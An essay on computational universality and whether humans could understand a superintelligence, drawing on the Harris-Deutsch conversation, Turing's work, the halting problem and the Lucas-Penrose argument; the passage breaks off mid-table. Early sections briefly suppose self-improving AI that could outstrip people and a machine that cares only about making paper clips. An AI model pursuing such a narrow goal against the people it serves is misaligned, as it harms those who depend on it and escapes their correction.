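# Universality of Computation and the Cognitive Gap Between Humans and Superintelligence

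## The question and the terms it turns on

A universal computer is a machine that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Phones and laptops are universal computers, or near enough. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists disagree about whether, if human brains are universal too, a person could come to understand whatever any other mind, even a superintelligence, understands. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all cognitive work. Some hold that the cognitive gap, the difference between what a human and a superintelligence can understand, results only from differences in speed, memory and knowledge, and that people can acquire more of each. Others think there may be ideas that people could not understand however long they worked at them.

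Both positions came up in a conversation between Sam Harris, an American writer and podcast host, and David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of the theory of quantum computation (computing that exploits the quantum behaviour of matter). Harris released it as a podcast episode, *Surviving the Cosmos* (2015), in December and published the transcript the following August (Harris, 2016). They were discussing Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which argues that people can explain anything that anyone can explain. Harris wanted to believe this but doubted it on evolutionary grounds. Natural selection did not tune human intuitions to the very small, the very large, the very fast or the very old. He called the progress people have made in those domains a happy accident and saw no reason to expect the luck to continue. He suggested that a superintelligent alien who came to Earth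 to teach us everything knowable might get no further than a human would get teaching quantum computation to a chicken.

Deutsch thought the comparison was wrong. He replied that explanations consist of information, and that physical objects can process information in only one basic way, the kind of computation that Charles Babbage and Alan Turing worked out. Human brains and all computers, present or future, can therefore perform the same computations, and they differ only in memory, speed and the knowledge they hold. Deutsch doubted that slow neurons are the chicken's problem, since its neurons are much like ours. But its memory is certainly too small, and it does not know how to learn a language or what an explanation is. He guessed that a chimpanzee has enough memory and lacks only the knowledge, though supplying it would take some sort of nanosurgery that he presumed to be very immoral.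 Humans already have that knowledge, and for thousands of years they have extended their memory and speed with language, writing and, lately, computers. If the alien's lesson needed a terabyte and a brain could hold only a hundred gigabytes, people could add the difference with implants.

Deutsch's claim about the chimpanzee is a guess, as he said, and nobody has tried the surgery. It still matters a good deal, because the chimpanzee is his only example of a creature that would cross a cognitive gap with new knowledge alone.

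Harris then turned from the alien to a machine. He feared software that improves itself until it is to us as we are to chickens, and he worried about how fast it would think and whether brain implants would arrive in time. Deutsch answered that such a program would be a person, that it would grow up in our culture much as a teenager does, and that it would be dangerous only in the way that people are. Harris asked whether people, if they were stupid enough, could build a machine that cared about nothing except making paper clips. Deutsch agreed that they could, and said that our culture has ways of catching such errors but they are imperfect.

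Harris then noticed that he had been hearing two claims as one. He restated the first, about computation, as the claim that there is a continuum of intelligence and a continuum of knowledge, and that computation of some kind can in principle always traverse them. The second, the reassurance about paper clips, was only an estimate of what sensible people would do. Deutsch accepted the distinction. He said universality is "a claim about what must be so", while a good outcome is "available to us if we play our cards right". He found it plausible that we will, but also that we won't.

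So universality does not guarantee that advanced AI is safe. A chess player can later come to understand every move the opponent made and still have lost the game. Deutsch believes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a program with the full range of human thought) would pose no greater risk than humans do, and a later interview, *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, starts from that belief. But in the conversation with Harris, he based it on a view of how morality and culture correct their errors, and someone could reject that view while accepting everything he says about computation.

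### Programs, knowledge and explanations

Hardware is the physical part of a computer, including its chips, wiring and memory. A program is a set of instructions that the hardware carries out, and software is the general name for programs. A universal computer can take on a new job when someone changes only its software. Deutsch's favourite illustration is the washing machine, which he discussed with the psychologist Steven Pinker in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Walker. Half a century ago, the electronics in a washing machine could only run washes. General-purpose chips then became so cheap that manufacturers found it easier to buy one and program it to wash clothes. A universal device can still be bad at most jobs, however. Pinker objected that it would be unwise to play video games on that chip, and Deutsch conceded that the input and output parts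 have to suit the task.

Deutsch applies the same division to minds. He told Harris that an AI is a kind of program, though most people picture a kind of machine. He told Pinker, "I am a computer program," and was careful not to say "algorithm", because an algorithm in the strict mathematical sense always halts with the value of the function its designer wanted. A physicist who sets out to solve a problem may return after a year with a solution, a proof that there is none, or something nobody asked for.

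A suitable program can exist without anyone having it. A universal computer arrives almost empty, as Deutsch put it to Pinker, and the hard part is creating the knowledge of how to write the program. Digital Trends' *the father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person* quotes him as saying that AGI is the one kind of program we do not understand "even in principle", though he expects that we one day will. When Harris restated the claim about computation, he added that "we know what that process requires", and Deutsch did not object. This is true only in outline, because we know that crossing the continuum takes memory, time and the right program, but not which program is the right one.

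"Knowledge" also has an unusual sense in this debate. Many philosophers have defined it as true belief that the believer has good grounds for, so it requires a knower. Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, requires neither a believer nor grounds. He defines knowledge as true and useful information about the world that tends to keep its physical form once it has one. For example, a scientist throws away most rough notes but publishes the page that holds a real discovery, and other scientists study it. Genes also hold knowledge in this sense. In a passage from his book reproduced in the reader's notes *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, he adds that such information hardly ever arises except through evolution or thought.

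By Deutsch's definition, a library can hold knowledge that no living person understands. If a superintelligence printed out its physics and people shelved the volumes, humanity would possess that knowledge in this sense even if nobody understood any of it. Showing that people could store or transmit anything a superintelligence knows would therefore be a much weaker result than showing that they could understand it.

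They would have to understand an explanation. In everyday speech, an explanation answers a why question, and a Lancaster University guide defines it in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the modern discussion among philosophers of science begins with a stricter model that owes most to Carl Hempel, in which explaining an event means deducing it from laws of nature and the circumstances. Deutsch requires more than deduction or prediction. In his sense, which the notes titled *Explanation* summarise, an explanation is an account of what is there, what it does, and how and why. *The Reach of Explanations* (Deutsch, 2011) begins with the night sky, where the naked eye sees a few thousand glowing dots. Astronomers explain that the dots are spheres of hot gas, millions of kilometres across and light years away.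 A table could give the position of every dot for the next thousand years without explaining what the dots are.

The distinction matters once people get results from machines. Perfect forecasts from a superintelligence would not give people an explanation, and using the forecasts would not show that people understood anything.

### What counts as a superintelligence

Defining superintelligence by what a mind achieves leaves open how the mind achieves it. A superintelligent mind might have the same kinds of thoughts as we do, only faster or with more of them in mind at once, or it might have thoughts of a kind that no human could have. Deutsch denies that thoughts of this second kind can exist. He told Harris that better programs "will not be qualitatively any different from us". Harris assumes that such thoughts are possible in his chicken analogy.

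In the United States, "Super Intelligence" recently acquired an official meaning unrelated to this dispute. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order's text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new name to whatever federal law already counts as AI. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that this includes machine-based systems that predict, recommend or decide in order to meet goals set by people. A program that suggests films seems to fit that definition. A few days before the order, Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase was already a term of art.

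The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which members of Congress introduced that month, stays closer to the older usage. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that outdoes human cognition in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A machine can meet one of these conditions without the other. For example, it might be able to do enormous harm without having any thought that people could not follow.

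### Four ways to bridge the gap

Harris discussed whether we could "fuse our cognitive horizons" with a superintelligence. People who ask whether humans could bridge the gap may mean any of four things, and a trip to the garage illustrates most of them.

A driver whose car will not start can follow the mechanic's explanation that the alternator has stopped charging the battery, so there is no current to turn the engine. The driver can check the answer by turning the key after the repair. To match the mechanic's abilities, the driver would have to be able to find and fix the fault in the next car that came in. Merging with another mind has no full counterpart in ordinary life. The nearest thing is perhaps a cochlear implant, which sends signals straight to the auditory nerve, and the wearer comes to use these signals as hearing.

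Most drivers can check that their car runs without following how it works. They turn the key and the engine starts, but they never learn what an alternator is. In a clearer example from arithmetic, anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 times 97 is 8,633 without knowing how somebody found those two factors. A person can also follow an explanation without being able to check it. When a dishonest mechanic clearly describes a fault that the car does not have, the customer may understand every word and still be unable to tell that it is false.

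Matching also does not imply following. Native English speakers routinely put adjectives in the right order, but many could not follow a linguist's explanation of the rule. Merging does not imply following either, since a person can use a cochlear implant without knowing anything about how it processes sound.

A story Deutsch told Harris about the physicist Richard Feynman illustrates the difference between following someone's thinking and matching it. Deutsch had spent many months on what is now called the Deutsch algorithm, a very simple procedure for a quantum computer. When he began to describe it, Feynman stopped him after a sentence or two, rushed to the blackboard and produced the algorithm himself. Deutsch could follow all of it, since it was his own work, but he was flabbergasted and said he had never seen anything like it. The difference between them may have been one of speed,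 which Deutsch's theory allows for, and he admitted that he could not tell how much his few words had given away.

People also rely on minds whose reasoning they have neither followed nor checked. Harris observed that life is too short to check everyone's work, and Deutsch agreed that when he boards a plane he expects the maintenance crew to have worked to roughly the standard he would have set. This is trust in a process, and it does not close the gap in understanding. Chess has gone further in this direction than most fields. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* describes players who study the evaluations of chess engines and accept them even when no human can make sense of the moves, because the engines are unquestionably better. It also raises the question of whether scientists will come to treat machine-made discoveries the same way. Chess is easier to check, though. Anyone can read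 the result of a game off the board, so a weak player can confirm that the engine won without understanding how. A proposed drug or a new theory of ageing offers no such clear result, and checking it may take years of trials.

The kind of bridging that matters depends on what people need from the other mind. The alien in Harris's example wants to teach, so the chicken analogy is about following what the alien teaches. An official deciding whether to switch on a machine-designed reactor needs, above all, to check the design.

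### What "in principle" leaves out

Deutsch claims that people could, in principle, understand a superintelligence. Something is possible in principle if neither logic nor the laws of physics rule it out, regardless of the time and resources required. Deutsch told Harris that people could "easily" enlarge their brains to take in the alien's terabyte, then corrected himself to say that this is easy in principle, because it breaks no law of physics. His use of the phrase rests on what he calls the momentous dichotomy, which holds that either the laws of nature forbid something or people can achieve it with the right knowledge.

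Harris tested this with a thought experiment. Two competent surgeons are stranded on an island with a friend who has appendicitis, and everything on the island has the consistency of soft cheese. They know all there is to know about removing an appendix, but they can't make a scalpel, so their friend dies. Deutsch agreed that there may well be no knowledge that would turn the island's materials into a scalpel, just as nobody starting from Earth can reach the nearest star within a year. He counts these as limits that physics sets for people in a particular place and time. More generally, something people can do in principle may become impossible when they have a deadline or only certain equipment. A theory might be understandable by humans in principle, yet impossible for any particular person to understand with the brain they have before they die.

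As plain text, the terabyte would run to about 170 billion words, and someone reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need close to 1,300 years to get through it. Deutsch's remedy is the implant. That may be a good remedy, but it makes the claim about people with implants, whereas Harris had introduced it as one about "human beings as we currently are".

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Deutsch on his podcast, disputed that anyone can expand a brain's memory and speed easily or without limit. He also asked whether people with very low literacy could explain quantum computing. By his figures, between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans in a national survey fell into the lowest level of literacy, where people cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence. Those figures are compatible with the answer that they could in principle, because that answer concerns what people could do if they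 had the right knowledge, and a survey measures only what they can do now. For the same reason, it is hard to see what survey result could count against that answer.

Something can also be possible in principle without anyone ever doing it. Deutsch believes that humans have had the capacity for science for as long as they have existed, which he puts at between 50,000 and 200,000 years, and that their cultures kept them from using it for nearly all of that time. Improvements came so slowly that geologists cannot tell apart artefacts from eras 10,000 years apart. If he is right, the people who made those artefacts could in principle have understood quantum computation, even though they never saw a written word.

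## What the universality of computation establishes

Deutsch's reply to Harris depends on ideas about computers that go back to 1936. Mathematicians then wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could decide, for any statement in a standard system of logic, whether the statement is provable. Showing that no such procedure exists requires an exact definition of a procedure. Turing (1936) gave one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* by examining what people do when they calculate, and he used the word "computer" for a person doing this work.

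### A clerk with pencil and paper

Turing imagined a clerk writing symbols on squared paper and reduced the work to its essentials. A strip of paper one square wide is enough, because the second dimension is only a convenience. The clerk needs only a finite number of symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would look too much alike to tell apart. He can also take in only a limited number of symbols at once. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Turing also assumed that the clerk has a finite number of states of mind, since with infinitely many he would confuse some of them. His next step then depends only on his state of mind and the symbols in front of him. He may change a symbol, look at a nearby square or enter a new state of mind.

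A machine can do all of this. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a finite number of internal states and a table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Turing justified the design by the limits of human memory. He also noted that a clerk can avoid complicated states of mind by writing more on the tape, so in calculation, at least, written notes can make up for limited mental capacity.

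### One machine runs another

The rules below define a machine that adds one to a binary number (one written only in 0s and 1s). The machine starts at the rightmost digit in a state called Carry.

| State | Symbol read | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 1 | 0 | One square left | Carry |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | Stay | Stop |
| Carry | Blank | 1 | Stay | Stop |

A universal machine, U, can do the same job although none of its own rules concern addition. Its tape begins with the three rules above, copied out in symbols. A snapshot of the adding machine follows, showing the number on its tape, a mark on the square it is reading and the name of its state. U repeatedly finds the mark in the latest snapshot, searches the copied rules for the one that matches the state and symbol there, and writes a new snapshot with the changes that rule requires. Here is U at work on 1011 (eleven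 in binary), with the marked square in round brackets.

| Latest snapshot | Rule that matches | New snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 (1), Carry | Carry, 1: write 0, move left, Carry | 1 0 (1) 0, Carry |
| 1 0 (1) 0, Carry | Carry, 1: write 0, move left, Carry | 1 (0) 0 0, Carry |
| 1 (0) 0 0, Carry | Carry, 0: write 1, stay, Stop | 1 (1) 0 0, Stop |

The result is 1100, or twelve. Swapping the 0s and 1s in the first two rules on the tape makes the same U subtract one, turning 1100 back into 1011. U itself has not changed, just as the chip in Deutsch's washing machine does not have to change to do a new job.

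Turing's universal machine works in much the same way. He encoded each table of rules as a string of letters and then as a whole number. For example, a machine that prints 010101 endlessly becomes a 47-digit number beginning 313325. If a superintelligence is a program, it can also be encoded as a number, though an enormously longer one, and in principle people could write it down and give it to a universal machine.

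### A theorem, a thesis and a physical principle

People often confuse three claims about universality that are not equally certain. The first, that universal machines exist, is a theorem. Turing proved it by writing out the full table of rules for a machine that can simulate any machine that fits his definition.

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a definite procedure. Nobody can prove it as a theorem, because "anything a person could calculate" is an informal idea. Turing admitted that all arguments for it must be "appeals to intuition" and so "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". He supported it with an analysis of how a human clerk calculates, a proof that his definition of calculability is equivalent to a different one by the American logician Alonzo Church, and a long list of numbers that his machines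 can compute, including pi. Later definitions have also turned out to be equivalent, and logicians overwhelmingly accept the thesis. It covers only what a person could calculate by following rules, so it would still be true if an alien's brain could do something that no person could do that way.

Deutsch's answer to Harris covers aliens, so it needs a stronger claim. *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) supplies one by turning the Church-Turing thesis into a claim about nature. It states that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system", which includes any object people can experiment on. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original. The computer must also work "by finite means", meaning that each step involves only a finite part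 of the machine and follows a rule that someone could state in full.

Turing's machine does not satisfy this principle in classical physics. Classical quantities vary continuously, so a classical object has more possible states than there are ways to fill in a finite stretch of tape. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued mathematically that it can perfectly simulate any physical system with a finite-dimensional state space (roughly, one with a limited number of distinguishable states). He cited work on black holes suggesting that anything inside a surface of limited area is such a system. He concluded that quantum theory is compatible with his principle, but wrote that whether the principle holds in nature must remain open "until the state space and dynamics of the universe are ...".

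So the principle is a conjecture. Deutsch compared its status to that of the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute that law, but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would. He added that people can do mental arithmetic only because the laws of physics happen to allow objects that add and multiply. His reply to Harris rests on this conjecture about physics, not on Turing's theorem. The conjecture is a good one, and no established theory contradicts it.

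The argument also applies to a superintelligence running on quantum hardware. Deutsch showed that a quantum computer can do some tasks faster than an ordinary one, but that it can compute exactly the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers as a Turing machine.

### Memory, time and the halting problem

Turing's machine never runs out of tape, but every real computer has a fixed amount of memory. Strictly speaking, that makes it a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Even some simple tasks are beyond a finite automaton. For example, it cannot check whether a row of opening brackets of any length is followed by the same number of closing brackets, because a long enough row needs more states to keep count than the machine has. When engineers call a laptop universal, they mean that it would be universal with unlimited memory.

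Universality also sets no limit on how long a simulation takes. U took three rounds of searching and copying to add one to eleven, while the adding machine did it in three moves. Another simulation might take longer than the age of the universe and still count as possible. Deutsch's principle sets no time limit either, since a perfect simulation in his sense can run slower than the thing it simulates.

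There are also questions that no computer can answer in every case, however much time and memory it has. The best known is whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever, which is called the halting problem. If someone had a Predictor, a program that always answered this question correctly, they could use it to write another program, the Spoiler. The Spoiler takes in the text of any program and runs the Predictor to find out whether that program would stop if it were given its own text. The Spoiler then runs for ever if the Predictor predicts that the program would stop, and stops if it predicts that the program would run for ever. When the Spoiler is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the Predictor predicts. The Predictor is therefore wrong in this case, so no program can always be right.

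Turing proved the closely related result that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will print digits forever, or even whether it will ever print a 0. He used this to show that the procedure the mathematicians wanted does not exist.

The proof does not depend on how fast or ingenious the Predictor is. If a superintelligence is a computer, the halting problem applies to it exactly as it does to us. It could escape this limit only if the laws of physics allowed a device that can compute more than any Turing machine. Deutsch pointed out that such a device would involve no contradiction. People could test one by running programs on an ordinary computer and seeing whether any stopped after the device had predicted that it never would. But no accepted theory of physics provides for such a device.

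The cognitive gap between humans and superintelligences could be very wide even though both face the same limit. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no single method can determine for every program whether it stops, but some minds can still settle more individual cases than others. For example, a program could go through the even numbers above two and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It stops only if such a number exists, and mathematicians have been trying to find out whether one does since 1742. A superintelligence might settle thousands of questions like this that people had failed to settle.

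### Is a person a universal computer?

The claim that a computer could simulate a brain is different from the claim that a brain could simulate any computer. For example, if Deutsch's principle is true, a big enough computer could simulate a chicken perfectly, but a chicken could not be taught to work through a table of rules. A human could run a superintelligence's program only if a universal computer could simulate the superintelligence and the human could do what a universal computer does.

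A bare brain cannot do that. Its size is limited, so according to the physics that Deutsch cites, it has a limited number of distinguishable states. This makes it a finite automaton, like a laptop. But a person with an unlimited supply of paper can do everything Turing's clerk does. The clerk will make mistakes and eventually die, but another clerk could take over, because the next step depends only on the tape, the place reached on it and the current state of mind.

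The clerk also needs to know very few rules. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) describes a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, discovered by Turlough Neary and Damien Woods. Its whole table of rules has thirty entries and would fit on a postcard. Someone who could follow the table without mistakes, and who had enough paper and time, could run any program, including a superintelligence's if it has one. The person would not need to know what the program was for. John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment is about whether anyone would understand anything as a result.

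So humans are universal computers only when they have something like paper to write on. This poses little problem for Deutsch, who counts writing as an extension of memory. But the universal computer in his argument is then a person together with a great deal of equipment, and the equipment would hold most of the superintelligence's program.

Two leading AI researchers argued in public over a similar premise in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, was the guest on *EP20* (2025) of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, published on 15 December. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are terrible at because they lack the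 speed and memory to search the possible moves.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning. But he said that a general system, "in the Turing Machine sense", can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and AI foundation models as "approximate Turing Machines". He also found it amazing that people could invent chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

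LeCun and three colleagues answered the following February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately universal. Even if brains are, they add, finite memory, time and attention limit people to "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

Much of this disagreement arises because Hassabis was talking about what a brain could do in theory, and LeCun about what brains can do in practice. LeCun's explanation of why people play chess badly fits Deutsch's view, since it appeals only to speed and memory. Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument about the unaided brain. Hassabis also claimed more than universality supports. Turing's machine can run any program that someone puts on its tape, but it does not learn, and a system that can run every program may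 have no way of finding the one it needs.

Humans can handle only a tiny sliver of the possible problems, but the same is true of every finite mind. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 settings, so there are 2 to the power of 1,024 possible rules that give a yes or no answer for each setting, a number with 309 digits. With a hundred switches, just writing down a typical rule would take about 10 to the power of 30 binary digits, far more than all the computers on Earth can store. A superintelligence could not shorten the task, because a typical rule has no pattern to exploit. It too would handle only a sliver of the possible problems, though this argument does not settle whether its sliver would contain ideas that people could never reach.

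### The Lucas-Penrose objection

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose raise a more radical objection, that no computer could do everything a human mind does. Lucas published his argument in 1961, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

Their argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem applies to any set of axioms and mechanical rules of proof that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that nobody can use it to prove a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a statement that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". If the rules are consistent, they cannot prove it, so it is true. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, whereas a machine that works by those rules cannot prove it. Since this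 holds for every such machine, he concluded that the mathematician's mind is not a machine. Penrose concluded further that brains must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he looked for it in a future theory of quantum gravity.

The standard reply, made by the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960, is that the mathematician has shown only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, which a machine can also prove. To go further, the mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent, and it is hard to see how anyone could know this about rules that are supposed to describe all of their own reasoning. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, believed that his axioms were sound until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in 1902. Penrose answered that mathematicians correct such mistakes, and that what matters is what they would accept after careful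 thought. But people who can correct their mistakes may still be unable to certify in advance that none remain. Most logicians who have written about the argument reject it, and I do not think Lucas and Penrose can overcome Putnam's reply.

Refuting the argument from Gödel does not prove that brains are computable. Deutsch's principle is a claim about physics, and Penrose could turn out to be right about the physics for other reasons. That would undermine Deutsch's argument, but it would not establish Harris's conclusion, because humans would then have an ability that a superintelligence running on ordinary computers lacked. The alien might or might not share that ability.

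### How little universality takes

Universality is also very common, and systems far simpler than a brain have it. One is Rule 110, a cellular automaton in which a row of black and white cells all change together according to a fixed rule. At every step, a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black, a white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and every other cell stays the same. Schuurmans cites Matthew Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal in a slightly weakened sense, because the row must start with a pattern that repeats without end, whereas a Turing machine can start with a finite input on an otherwise blank tape.

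Schuurmans showed that a language model can be part of a universal computer too. A model that can take in only a limited length of text is a finite automaton, so he connected one, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory. A short program fetched an instruction from the memory, gave it to the model as a prompt, and stored what the model's answer specified. Schuurmans wrote prompts to represent the 15 states of Neary and Woods's machine. Two of the 30 entries in its table call for the same response, which left 29 cases to check. The model, which he had not retrained, gave the right output in all 29. If the memory is unlimited, the combined system can therefore run any program. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that a language model does not need the external memory, because it can work from the text it has produced.

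Schuurmans reported, however, that the model's behaviour was brittle and that some other models failed altogether. He could not get the model to reliably follow instructions of the form "if this, do one thing, otherwise do another", which beginners learn in their first programming lessons, so he rewrote every instruction to avoid this form. The resulting system was still as universal as any computer can be.

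Computational universality cannot be what separates people from chickens, or minds that understand from machines that only calculate. A row of black and white cells can be computationally universal, and nobody in this debate believes that it could understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch agrees that computational universality is not enough for understanding, so he credits people with a second, much rarer property, explanatory universality.

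## The argument that people can understand anything that can be explained

Deutsch thinks that a person can create and understand any explanation that any other mind could, whether that mind belongs to an alien or runs on a machine. He calls this supposed ability explanatory universality, and he calls an entity that has it a universal explainer. He made his case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in two later essays and in several interviews. His argument amounts to this:

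1. An explanation is a kind of information.
2. Physical objects can process information only by computing.
3. A human brain can carry out any computation that any other computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory.
4. People can add speed and memory until they have as much as any other being.
5. A brain can lack nothing else that understanding requires. If a concept needed special hardware, that hardware would itself be a computer, and people could build a substitute.

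If all five premises are true, Deutsch concludes, people can understand whatever any other mind understands.

Deutsch (2019) gives the shortest version of the argument in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, in response to the worry that AGIs might become so much better at thinking that people would be like insects to them. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains "can think anything that AGIs can", once technology has equalized speed and memory.

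According to the episode notes of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Deutsch believes that the universe is comprehensible but that nobody can ever understand it fully. He thinks people can understand any particular explanation, but he expects that they will always have more to explain.

### Spare parts for the mind

The premises about information and computation rest on a physical principle that Deutsch proposed in 1985. The principle is a well-supported conjecture, though he has sometimes described it as proven. In a passage from his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks", quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he wrote that the universality of computation "remained a guess until the 1980s" and that he proved it then. But his 1985 paper left open whether nature contains systems that his proof doesn't cover.

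The premise about speed and memory also needs qualifying. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2022 interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch said that people cannot literally run any program. Some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take them longer than the age of the universe. Patel also asked whether a finite supply of matter would end the growth of knowledge. Deutsch guessed that there is no such limit, but said that if there is one, it comes from cosmology rather than a defect in human hardware, and an alien would face it too.

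More memory would not help a mind that lacked some special organ of thought, so the argument also needs the premise about hardware. Deutsch defended it with the example of love. Suppose that people can love only because of one region of the brain, and that somebody is born without it. The region normally affects the rest of the brain by sending electrical signals and changing the concentrations of chemicals. An artificial device could calculate the necessary signals and chemical changes and produce them, which would enable the person to love. Deutsch thinks the same reasoning applies to mathematical insight, and to any concept that aliens have and humans do not.

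But the device in this example replaces a part that other human brains have, so engineers could study those brains to find out what the part does and where it connects. A human brain has no existing connections for a region that handles alien physics. Somebody would have to work out what the region computes, where its signals should go and what the rest of the brain should do with them. No known law of physics forbids this, so the premise may well be true in principle. If so, it supports the claim that people could acquire an alien's mental equipment, but it doesn't show that they could follow the alien with the brains they have now and plenty of paper.

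### Rees's aliens

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that there may be aspects of reality beyond the capacity of human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch replies by asking what "capacity" means. If it means speed and memory, computers can help people, as pencil and paper have long done. He quotes Einstein, who said he was cleverer with his pencil than without it.

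Deutsch thinks that if Rees means humans lack the right kind of mind, and that no equipment could make up for it, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable. Deutsch compares this to an appeal to the supernatural. He writes that anyone willing to believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain might as well have kept the Greek myth of Persephone, which explains the seasons by a goddess's comings and goings.

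This reply overlooks that Rees's aliens can explain the aspects of reality hidden from humans. The world might obey laws throughout and have a good explanation for everything in it, even if only aliens could grasp some of those explanations. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, but that does not make it supernatural. Deutsch can answer that humans and aliens explain things and chimpanzees do not, but then he has to show that there is only one kind of explainer.

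### What physics does not forbid

The reply to Rees rests on the momentous dichotomy, Deutsch's principle that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. In a passage reproduced in the newsletter *Travelling at the speed of light*, he divides changes to the physical world into three kinds. The laws of nature forbid some, such as sending a message faster than light. Others happen by themselves, as when stars form from hydrogen. The rest happen only where the necessary knowledge exists. Genes hold the knowledge of how to turn air and water into trees, and human brains hold the knowledge of how to turn raw materials into a radio telescope.

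The argument for the dichotomy rules out any third possibility. Suppose that some change broke no law of nature, yet nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew. As Harris restated the reasoning, this failure would itself be a regularity in nature, which the laws of nature would have to explain. The laws would therefore forbid the change after all. Deutsch gave the example of leaving the solar system. If people could never do it, some constant of nature, perhaps 1,000 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, would have to restrict the laws physicists already know.

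Harris suspected a trick like the one in the ontological argument, which tries to prove that God exists from the definition of a perfect being. By the same logic, he said, the most perfect possible chocolate mousse must exist, because a mousse that exists is better than one that doesn't. Deutsch replied that his argument is explanatory, and that anyone who denies the dichotomy has to accept that something supernatural controls the universe or that its laws do not explain what happens in it. He conceded that he could not prove the dichotomy. In *The Philosophy of Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2013) had already tried to build physics on a similar distinction, proposing to state all fundamental theories in terms of which physical transformations are possible and which are impossible.

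Learning an explanation physically changes a brain, so the dichotomy applies to learning. Unless some law of nature prevents a human brain from coming to understand an alien's theory, the right knowledge would make that possible. But the same is true of other brains. Deutsch told Harris that a 3-D printer accurate to a single atom could print a human being if it had the right program. Technicians with enough knowledge could presumably rebuild a chicken's brain, atom by atom, until it understood quantum computation. The premises about computation and added memory would apply to the chicken too. Yet Deutsch does not count chickens as universal explainers. He thinks that people differ because they can create the knowledge they need, and the universality of computation does not give anyone that ability.

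### The jump to universality

In the 2019 essay, Deutsch writes that any universal computer can emulate any other, and "hence" that human brains can think whatever AGIs can. That "hence" is his only step from computing to understanding, but emulating a computation is not obviously the same as having the thought. He told Patel that his reasons had a hardware half and a software half. He defended the hardware half and then turned to explanations. He answered the suggestion that some concepts might be beyond us with the argument about replacement brain parts, which is also about hardware. He did not explain why human software should be able to reach every explanation.

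*The Beginning of Infinity* contains an argument that might fill this gap. Deutsch describes systems that people improved gradually for some limited purpose until one more improvement gave the system unlimited range within some domain. He calls this a jump to universality. For example, a scribe who draws one picture for each word needs a new picture for every new word. Scribes may have introduced signs for sounds only to make a few foreign names easier to write, but a couple of dozen such signs are enough to write every word in the language, including words that nobody has coined yet.

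Big Think's *Turing, and Constructor Theory, and The Logic of Universal Survivors* lists the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns from punched cards, and Babbage's calculating engines among the earlier jumps. It also reports Deutsch's observation that all such systems are digital, meaning they combine separate symbols according to rules. Digital systems can correct small errors by returning each symbol to the nearest permitted one. In a system of continuous quantities, errors would build up until they ruined any long calculation. Times Higher Education's *The Beginning of Infinity*, a review of Deutsch's book, says he regards the jump made by computers as a seminal moment in human culture.

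He believes that our ancestors' minds made a similar jump.

| System | Before the jump | What changed | Range afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
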